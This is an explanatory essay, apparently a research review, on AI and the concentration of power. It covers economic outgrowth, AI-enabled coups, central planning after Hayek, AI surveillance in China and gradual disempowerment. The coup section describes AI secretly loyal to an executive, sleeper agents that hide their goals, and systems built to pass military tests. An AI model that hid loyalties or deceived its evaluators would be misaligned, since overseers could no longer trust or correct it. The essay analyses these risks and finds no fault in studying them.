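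No country makes everything it needs, however. The US could not produce advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML, and learning to build them would take time. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leading country that produced more than half of world output before the cut would still do so afterwards, and if its economy doubled at least once a year, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to negotiate terms that preserved its lead.

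The spread of technology is a more serious objection. In the example above, each economy learns only from itself. If every discovery spread immediately, both growth rates would depend on the two economies' combined output, so they would be equal and the split would stay at 60 to 40. In practice technology spreads more slowly, but Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century partly by adopting inventions from abroad. Davidson notes that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. A foreign company can also train its own AI on the answers of one it rents, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

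Commerce would spread the technology even without spies or imitators. AI can supply abundant research and management, but most of the world's factories, machines and workers are outside the US. American companies would make a great deal of money by having their AI instruct workers in German factories, for example, and the robots those workers built would be in Germany. If several American AI companies competed for this business, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. To stop the technology from spreading this way, the US government would have to forbid its companies from making some of their most lucrative sales, which would leave Americans poorer in the short run.

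Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely case is a US-led bloc extending its current restrictions on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, though a small group that had seized control of the US might also try. He is unsure how much technology would spread after AGI. Many secrets now spread through people who change jobs or spy for another country, and those channels could close if a laboratory were staffed entirely by AI.

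Members of a winning bloc might fear being the next to fall behind. If a hundred people each controlled an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Knowing this, all hundred might prefer a rule against leaving anyone behind. Davidson doubts that this would restrain a single country, whose government can stop its regions from breaking away, or a bloc held together by a shared ideology.

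An economic lead might also be temporary. Once the leader reaches the limits of technology, it stops growing and the others eventually catch up, unless it has already taken most of the solar system's resources.

One company could conceivably outgrow everybody, though Davidson thinks this unlikely. It would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI, and so on nearly all of the world's useful thinking. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital, far too much to buy. But if the company started with $1 trillion of robots and factories that could double their own number every month, it would have

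$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

after nine months. Davidson originally bet against this because he expected the doubling time soon after AGI to be about a year. He later judged it more plausible, reasoning that the company would by then have AI well beyond AGI. In one respect a company is better placed than a country, since it can more easily refuse sales that would help its competitors. It would also need its government to stand by while it built up an industrial base that could produce weapons.

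### Coups with the help of AI

A few people inside the company or government that controls the first superintelligence might take that control for themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power in a state, including an established democracy.

Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to cooperate. AI could replace these people with machines that obey only the leader. During a crisis, for instance, an army might rush to buy robot soldiers while the head of state insists that they obey their commander-in-chief. If developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first, some will carry out illegal orders. After a coup, strikes would have little effect because machines would be doing the work, and the new ruler could replace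 even the coup's original supporters.

AI could also have secret loyalties. Suppose a chief executive has replaced the company's engineers with obedient AI. Without any other human knowing, the executive could order it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until an army installs one of these systems in its weapons. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, though only as demonstrations. An army would test its systems before using them, but a developer far ahead of the inspectors might know how to make the systems pass.

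Finally, a few executives or officials could take power by keeping the best AI for themselves, perhaps on grounds of security, and having millions of copies plan strategy, design weapons or hack into robots the army already owns. They might not need to control most of the army. In past coups, a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest stayed out of it.

Forethought thinks the danger of a coup is considerably greater if one project leads the field, but still serious if several are equally capable. Competition between AI companies does not stop a head of state from demanding loyal systems from all of them. If the leading country already had a decisive strategic advantage, the plotters of a coup there would also gain control over the rest of the world.

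### The gaps in late 2026

No company had a commanding lead among publicly available models in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record in mathematics, while Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that newer models from the same two companies topped the index by November.

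A model can score high on an index and still be unable to replace staff. Epoch AI also gives models some of its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results as it would judge a person's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. Hong later tested their successors, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

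In December 2026, open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones. For each leading open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. That lag had been 64 days when Kimi's parameters were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Such short lags support Davidson's view that AI technology is hard to contain.

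Open models lagged further behind closed ones in cybersecurity, which matters more than most skills to anyone trying to seize power or stop others from seizing it. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, and it scored where closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

All these comparisons cover only public models. As Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the true lag is longer than 93 days. For the same reason, two companies whose public models score about the same could have private models that are far apart. This matters because the first-project argument depends on the most capable model the leader has, even if it is unreleased.

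Computing power is much less evenly spread than AI models, particularly between the US and China. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as its American competitor Nvidia. Huawei's best chip also has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. On these figures, Huawei will produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. They attribute much of the gap to US export controls, which restrict sales to China of the machines needed to make the densest chips. China is unlikely to have its own versions of these machines before 2030.

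The difference also shows up in satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units on the roofs of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, to work out how much power the buildings could use and then how many chips they probably held. Their estimate is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

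China lacks good chips more than it lacks buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates the capacity of China's data centres at more than 24 gigawatts, a little under half of the 56 gigawatts in the US.

Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting chips in other countries. In October 2026, the Russian trade site ServerNews reported an estimate that these rentals gave them the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and would give them 2.8 million by the end of 2027 (*Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, 2026). Huawei's 1.5 million chips, at half an H100 each, would equal about 750,000 H100s, so foreign data centres may be at least as important to China as its own leading chipmaker. The 2027 figure is doubtful because a US rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of remote access.

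Chip controls also fit Hadshar and MacAskill's view that a state can restrain a company that becomes too powerful. They forbid some very profitable sales, and some of the world's most valuable companies have had to comply. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated going further during the summer by banning open-weight models, but decided against it. However, officials can count chips and stop them at a border, whereas an intelligence explosion could begin with a company's own software improving faster on chips it already has. Officials would have to recognise this in time.

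### How a small lead could become decisive

An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do AI research. Epoch AI tested how close models are to this by having AI agents try to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents had never seen the human technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human technique produced.

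This is evidence that those agents could not yet replace researchers, but it concerns a single technique, and AI can speed up research long before it can invent new methods unaided. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models for METR, an organisation that tests what AI can do. They found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Poor measurement makes it harder to stop a leading project in time, and a government that learned of an intelligence explosion only from the next public model might be too late to intervene.

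The sizes of today's gaps say little about what would happen after that, because a lag of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It also estimates that the length of the tasks that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. So the closed models can do tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long,

which is a useful advantage but hardly a basis for ruling the world. Now suppose that AI took over AI research and the doubling time fell to two weeks. A rival that followed exactly the same path 4.4 months later would be more than nine doublings behind, and the leader could handle tasks roughly 750 times as long.

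This calculation may understate the danger, because the rival might not be able to follow the leader's path. A leader that used its best models only for its own research would give others less to copy. It could also use its advantage to attract investment and buy most of the available chips. A country with a small fraction of the leader's computing power would probably progress more slowly even if it stole the software. But two companies in the same country can buy the same chips and hire the same people, so neither may be able to build up a lead of even a few weeks.

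It might equally overstate the danger, because task length is only a rough measure of power. A leader whose AI can complete projects 750 times as long does not have 750 times as many soldiers or factories. If research soon needed new chip plants or slow physical experiments, task length would again take months to double. If progress reached a ceiling, the rival would reach it 4.4 months after the leader, and the leader could rule only if it had used those months to disarm the rival, take over its government or stop its research.

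## Does AI make central planning work better than dispersed decisions?

A group that came to rule everyone would still have to run an economy. Advanced AI might weaken one of the most influential twentieth-century arguments for dispersing decisions, which was that no central authority, however powerful, could know enough to run one well.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

The argument comes from the socialist calculation debate. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not use resources efficiently. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices, and planners cannot tell which use of a machine is worth its cost. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek replied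 that no board could obtain that information.

Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he argued that an economy also depends on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a ship is about to sail half empty, and another knows that a machine is idle. These facts change daily, and some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can act on it but could not write it down. Statistics cannot convey knowledge of local circumstances either, because they group together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may determine how someone should use them. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decision.

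That person also needs to know how the rest of the economy is changing, and Hayek thought people can learn just enough about this from prices. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises. Thousands of manufacturers then use less tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce.

Part of this argument depends on technology. A planner is more likely to succeed if machines can record more of what people know and the planner can process more of those records.

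### A model of who should decide

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, turned this into a mathematical model, which can describe a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. No contract covers everything that might happen, so whoever owns a café decides whatever the contract leaves open. The parties first agree who will own the cafés. Each then chooses how much effort to put into things a contract cannot specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they run the business and divide the proceeds. People make more effort when they expect to keep more of what it produces. A form of ownership is efficient if it gives the largest total gain after subtracting the cost of the effort.

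The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The rule supposes that the parties arrive one at a time, and it pays each party the average of what it adds on arrival across all possible orders. The managers can cooperate only through headquarters. The two managers and headquarters can arrive in six orders. In three of these, a given manager arrives before headquarters and can only work alone. In one, the manager joins headquarters before the other manager arrives, and in the remaining two the manager arrives last.

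The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the proportion, between 0 and 1, of the value of their effort that managers who own their cafés could still get without headquarters. If a little extra effort adds v when a manager works with headquarters and only one café, the manager's reward for it has the following parts.

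| Who is present | Weight | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager alone | 1/2 | 0 | αv |
| The manager and headquarters | 1/6 | λv | v |
| Everyone | 1/3 | same in both cases | same in both cases |

So managers make more effort under central ownership if

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has at least as much reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés as when it doesn't. Central ownership is therefore more efficient whenever λ exceeds 1 + 3α. For example, if managers could obtain a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is more efficient once coordination makes their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

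This assumes that headquarters can run a café without its manager, but in Hayek's world only the manager has the necessary knowledge. A café whose manager is absent is therefore useless to headquarters, and owning it brings no coordination gain. Central ownership only removes what the managers could have earned alone, so they have less reason to make an effort. In the model, decentralised ownership is therefore always more efficient as long as local knowledge cannot be transferred.

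Headquarters may also be unable to keep track of everything it owns. If there are N managers and it can process information about only K of their cafés, central ownership is more efficient when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the threshold is about 2.49 if headquarters can process five and 1.24 if it can process all ten. A chain with a coordination gain of 1.5 would meet the condition only in the second case.

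However, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The chain that can process only five cafés might still do better under central ownership, perhaps because headquarters' efforts matter far more than the managers'. A coordination gain below the threshold therefore does not prove that decentralisation is better. The conditions also concern only which ownership is efficient, so they do not show that the managers would be better off, and a manager loses bargaining power once headquarters has copied their knowledge.

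Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI makes central ownership more efficient in two ways. It makes local knowledge easier to transfer by digitising old records, learning experts' unwritten habits from transcripts of their work, and finding patterns, such as signs of fraud, that no person could list. It also increases the amount of information a central decision-maker can process, because a model can read hundreds of pages at once and look up whatever else it needs. They expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and local managers with less freedom.

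The model suits a café chain better than a whole economy. It applies the same coordination gain to every combination of assets, although two branches of one chain probably gain more from common direction than a bakery and a shipyard would. It also omits market prices and direct dealings between managers. Managers who could adjust to one another without a headquarters, as Hayek's tin users did, would have less need for central ownership.

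### Chains that centralised before modern AI

Companies were using computers to take decisions away from shop managers forty years ago. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that forecast how many customers would visit each shop. The company used it to tell managers when to mix dough, which varieties to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said its managers' responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". In 1987 Walmart began linking all its stores to headquarters by satellite, so that staff there could see what each store was selling. Central managers, rather than store managers, then decided what each store would stock.

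Large chains have also taken over much of American retailing. According to figures Brynjolfsson and Hitzig collected, retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Across the private sector, the four largest firms' share of sales in each industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Firms that invest more in information technology also tend to grow larger.

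Most of this happened before modern AI, so it is not evidence of modern AI's effects. Market concentration is also different from centralised decision-making. One company could buy every bakery in a country and let the bakers run them as before. Even a chain of three shops might dictate every recipe. Concentration also has other possible causes, such as investors who buy up small firms and merge them. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence, because their headquarters took over decisions that local managers used to make. However, companies that tried this and failed are less likely to become famous. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave it to future research to test whether firms that adopt AI become more centralised.

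### What could keep decisions local

AI can bring central expertise to local decision-makers as well as local knowledge to the centre. The head office of a café chain knows how to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and comply with employment law. If an independent café could get the same expertise from AI, its owner would have less reason to join a chain. In the model, this would raise α. With ten cafés and a headquarters that can process information from all of them, raising α from 0.2 to 0.8 increases the threshold from 1.24 to 1.98. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention this possibility but think that centralisation will still prevail where coordination matters a lot. Much depends on who can use the best AI models and at what price.

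Distance also favours local decisions, since no signal travels faster than light. Financial firms place their trading programs close to the exchange for this reason, a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to react, and the delays between planets are far longer. But making decisions locally doesn't necessarily disperse power, since a drone that reacts on its own can still be carrying out a general's plan.

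Contracts between machines would be incomplete too, because nobody can foresee every situation and machines that respond to one another create new ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that separate AI agents might therefore need the power to decide for themselves, as human managers do. Their argument is most convincing if the agents have different goals. Managers in the model need to own something because otherwise they would make too little effort. If a company staffed its headquarters and all its branches with copies of one obedient AI, the branches would need no such incentive.

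Local people may also handle unusual cases better. AI learns most easily from situations that appear often in its data, but an experienced radiologist may recognise a disease that rarely appears there. Some tastes are hard to predict for the same reason. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this human advantage to shrink as AI gets better at learning from a few examples.

Law and preference could keep decisions dispersed even if AI were better at everything. Governments can block mergers, restrict the pooling of personal data, or require a licensed doctor or pilot to take responsibility. People may want a human judge to pass sentence even if a machine would do so more consistently. These protections last only as long as people with power support them. If centralisation is more efficient, they also reduce economic output, and a country that keeps them might fall behind one that does not.

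### From firms to states

Some socialist writers have argued that companies like Walmart show how a whole economy could be planned. But Walmart buys and sells at prices it does not set alone, and its customers can shop elsewhere if it plans badly. A planner who controlled a whole economy would have no outside prices to learn from and no competitors to reveal mistakes, so Walmart's success does not answer Mises's argument. None of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's cases involves AI planning a national economy.

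An AI planner could calculate prices. Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the facts would have to assign each resource a number much like a price. But the planner would first need the facts, and in a market many of them don't exist until people try things. A baker doesn't know how many customers would pay for rye bread until the loaves are on the shelf. A central AI could run such experiments too, perhaps more systematically than bakers do, provided it allowed products and methods it expected to fail.

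The economist Daron Acemoglu objected in Project Syndicate in 2023 that the main problem with central planning is political. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s, and Acemoglu argues that a better computer would not have saved them. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain from Ukraine as possible. With better information, he could have found more. Greater efficiency makes central control more attractive only to people who trust those in control or can remove them.

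Acemoglu also doubts that markets will keep information dispersed. A few companies develop the leading AI models, and a large part of humanity might get its information from a single one. Hayek's followers have often used his argument against regulation, but Acemoglu thinks governments may now need to regulate to keep information decentralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly worry that large firms can afford more lobbying, and that a firm whose AI selects and summarises the news can influence what voters discuss.

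### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence about state use of AI concerns control of the population rather than of production. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition helped Chinese local governments prevent unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies, which they identified among about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

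Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its security agencies' purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires had desk jobs.

It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Places that expect trouble buy more of it, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which local officials cannot control. When there is unrest elsewhere in the country, conditions such as storms and heavy rain affect whether people go out to demonstrate. The researchers calculated how much unrest the weather would normally lead to in each prefecture, then checked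 whether it led to less where the police already had more AI.

A one-standard-deviation larger stock of police AI reduced the effect of protest-prone weather by about a quarter, and a larger stock of AI and cameras together reduced it by at least half. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result isn't simply due to some places being richer or better run.

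Repression also helped the AI industry. A company that won its first police contract in a place with recent unrest produced about ten more software products within two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Some of these were for commercial customers. So an autocracy's demand for control could help pay for the technology that keeps it in power, and the autocracy could avoid the economic stagnation that many economists expect.

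The estimate for police AI alone is not very precise, and in two of the four versions of the calculation it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The weather is random, but places that bought more AI may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. They do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI. Their data also end before the arrival of language models that can read everything a population writes.

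### Can a regime know its own people?

Chinese protests since then are hard to interpret. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, point out that recorded dissent in China kept rising while digital surveillance expanded. An analysis for Sky News, reported by Tibetan Review, found 48% more incidents in the first eleven months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. But the *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) from Freedom House, which collects these data, recorded 846 protests between April and June 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier.

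Freedom House attributes much of the fall to a censorship campaign that began in February. It gathers most of its data from Chinese social media and estimates that the campaign halved the number of posts about protests on Douyin, China's version of TikTok. It found that two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 such posts had disappeared even before the campaign. Better censorship therefore looks like less protest in the data. More protest does not show that surveillance is failing, because there might have been even more without it. Homeowners and workers lead most of the protests, often over property fees or unpaid wages, and the government may not see all of these protests as a threat.

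Autocrats also have a version of Hayek's problem. People who are afraid hide what they think, so the government has less to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. An earlier summary of the research, in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports an experiment with AI and data on Chinese censorship. The AI censored less accurately where there had already been more repression. Its accuracy fell furthest during crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and extra data did not easily solve the problem.

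In *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) describes how Chinese internet users invent puns and code words faster than censors can collect examples, so AI does the first scan and people judge the doubtful cases. Law says it is unclear whether AI has made control cheaper. A Taiwanese institute estimated that China spent 1,332 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,190 billion. Newer language models may weaken the argument that users can outpace censors, since a model that understands wordplay might recognise a new pun without having seen it before, though it would still have trouble detecting the views of people who say nothing.

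Prediction is harder than censorship because serious opponents of a regime are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it will probably find all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

innocent people. Only one suspect in a thousand is then a real threat. The government can investigate everyone, which wastes resources and makes enemies, or it can raise the threshold for suspicion and miss some of its opponents.

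Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of computing power can remove this dilemma. Their arithmetic doesn't prove this, because a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in ten thousand would produce only a hundred false alarms, which the police could easily check. AI could also do much of the checking, and a sufficiently brutal government may not mind detaining ten thousand innocent people. Two of their other points do not depend on the error rate: people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and officials manipulate the system for their own purposes. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly gave some bank customers red health codes, which were meant for people who might have Covid, to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. As a result, the central government's data showed a risk of infection rather than a banking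 scandal.

A government that does identify its opponents must still get someone to act against them. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) stresses that the people who enforce a regime's orders can shirk, disobey or defect. In Iran, AI cameras used to detect women without headscarves did not end defiance of the dress code, and surveillance did not prevent huge protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Enough of the regime's forces were willing to shoot, but a ruler with robot soldiers would not depend on people's willingness to do so.

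AI may make the most difference to governments that are becoming more authoritarian but do not yet have a large police state. China combined its cameras with a network of neighbourhood committees and local party officials that had taken decades to build. Carrozza and colleagues argue that other governments can now buy much of the same capability ready-made, and that this appeals to elected leaders as well as to dictators. Eleven African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance, according to a study cited in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026).

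General-purpose AI further reduces the work that surveillance takes. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, a case study from October 2026, describes users whom OpenAI banned after they used its chatbot to debug a tool for monitoring social media. Their promotional material explained how the tool's findings could reach Chinese embassies and agents watching protests abroad. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) warns that AI sharply reduces the labour that mass surveillance requires under any kind of government. A democracy that installs such a system to fight crime may find it hard to dismantle, particularly once it is connected to the national identity database, and the next government will inherit it.

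## Would people keep a say in a world of many competing AI systems?

Preventing any single ruler or planner from taking over would not by itself keep people in charge of their own lives. Fifty governments and a thousand companies, none able to dominate the others, could all replace their staff with AI because it is cheaper and better and because their competitors are doing it too. Power would remain dispersed among the organisations, but none of them would need people any more.

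Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its future without a coup, a sudden leap in AI's abilities or even an AI that seeks power. Economies, states and cultures have served people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems have needed people's work and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

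### Systems that need people

In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending, and workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and can pay for it because somebody needs the customer's work too. If AI does all the work, wages stop, and businesses lose much of their reason to make what people want and may trade mainly with one another instead. People also lose the power to influence companies by striking or by refusing jobs at companies whose business they object to, because AI can do the work.

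Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to choose the sum, and AI may be able to do both. A business can also copy a trained AI for the price of computing power, without paying payroll tax or a minimum wage. People may not train for a profession they expect AI to take over, which leaves employers with little choice but to use AI.

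Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of public schooling and political rights to this need. If most tax came from AI companies and machines did the policing, a government would lose little by closing schools or ignoring protests, even if nobody in it was planning a coup. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI advice about which laws to pass, and the laws could become too complicated for citizens to understand without an AI of their own.

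Dependence on people has also limited how harmful a culture can become. People had to pass on beliefs and customs, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI can write, recommend and respond to stories and arguments, some ideas may spread because machines reproduce them easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models would then adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is only a weak example of what the theory predicts, because it did little harm and people did much of the spreading.

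People might be slow to object because they could be getting richer at first. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live well but decide less and less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even necessities, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Much more would have to go wrong for that to happen, since governments would also have to stop protecting their citizens.

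A healthy institution might correct a failing one. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then rely on the government for money while it no longer relied on their taxes, so their security would depend on the government staying democratic. The companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying against the tax.

### The intelligence curse

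No government has yet been able to do without people, so the evidence here is indirect. The nearest cases are countries that depend on oil or minerals for revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) starts from the "resource curse", the tendency of such countries to do worse for ordinary citizens than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government funded by mining gains little revenue from educating people who don't work in mines. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that get their revenue from AI to have the same incentive to neglect people. On their view, Silicon Valley firms have offered engineers free meals and laundry because they needed the engineers, and would have no reason to continue if AI could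 do the engineers' work.

Incentives do not determine everything, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each, one autocrat had held power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog find that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Norway, by contrast, already had a stable democracy and honest officials when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

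So the people who benefited from oil could either vote their rulers out or frighten them. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and drones would make revolt hopeless, so people would have to rely on democracy. The oil analogy is more encouraging on this point than they suggest, because the United States and many other countries likely to grow rich from AI already hold elections, as Norway did. But Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and it still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army. Its experience therefore doesn't show whether democracy would survive if the state needed neither its citizens' taxes nor their work.

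AI also differs from oil in ways that could make the resource curse stronger or weaker. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving and can do the work of the people who would have staffed those industries. But AI models, unlike oil fields, can be copied. If competitors can do this within months, the models may earn little profit, and the wealth may go to whoever owns the chips, energy and land. An AI might also have goals of its own, in which case even its owners could lose control.

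### Competition against costly ways of life

Nick Bostrom had made a more general argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). If many kinds of mind compete freely and can copy themselves, those that put everything into earning and copying will come to outnumber those that also spend time on friendship, art, games or love. Such pursuits may have helped our ancestors survive or attract mates, but they might bring no advantage in an economy of digital minds. At the extreme, digital people might replace one part of their minds after another with more efficient software until none of them was conscious, even though their civilisation was still busy and ingenious.

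A simple case shows how strong this effect is. Two communities start with equal wealth and earn the same return on it. One reinvests all its income. The other spends a proportion s on festivals, long childhoods and leaving forests alone, and reinvests the rest. If wealth compounds continuously, then by the time the first community has grown by a factor of G, the second has grown by a factor of G^(1−s). The second community's share of their combined wealth is therefore

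G^(1−s) / (G + G^(1−s)) = 1 / (1 + G^s).

The result does not depend on the rate of return, so faster growth only brings it sooner. The table shows what happens if the second community spends a tenth of its income on its way of life.

| Growth of the community that reinvests everything | Years at a 5% return | Years if it doubles annually | Growth of the other community | The other community's share |
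|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 138 | 10 | 500-fold | 33% |
| 1 million-fold | 276 | 20 | 250,000-fold | 20% |
| 10 billion-fold | 461 | 33 | 1 billion-fold | 9% |

The community that spends a tenth never becomes poorer. If physical limits stopped all growth after a thousandfold increase, it would keep a third of the wealth for as long as the other left it alone. The result also depends heavily on the community spending a constant proportion of its income. If it instead spent the same amount every year as its income grew, its share would fall only to about 47%. Competition is therefore much harder on ways of life that become more expensive as people get richer than on those with a fixed cost.

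More than wealth is at stake, because a neighbour ten times as rich could buy the land that the forests stand on or build an army. Bostrom concluded that reliably protecting ways of life that put people at a competitive disadvantage would take a singleton, an authority without rivals. Only such an authority, he argued, could tax or restrain the fastest growers without falling behind them. This is awkward for pluralists, who fear such a concentration of power. The singleton might take a milder form, such as a treaty with a few firm rules, but the rules would have to bind everyone who could otherwise gain by ignoring them.

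### Ways to keep some influence

Income from shares in companies that use AI could replace wages. Many people own very little, though, and ownership has not always preserved influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite AI researcher Beren Millidge's example of England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution despite starting out far richer. An investor today can avoid the aristocrats' mistake by holding a slice of the whole stock market, but this won't help if the most valuable companies stay private.

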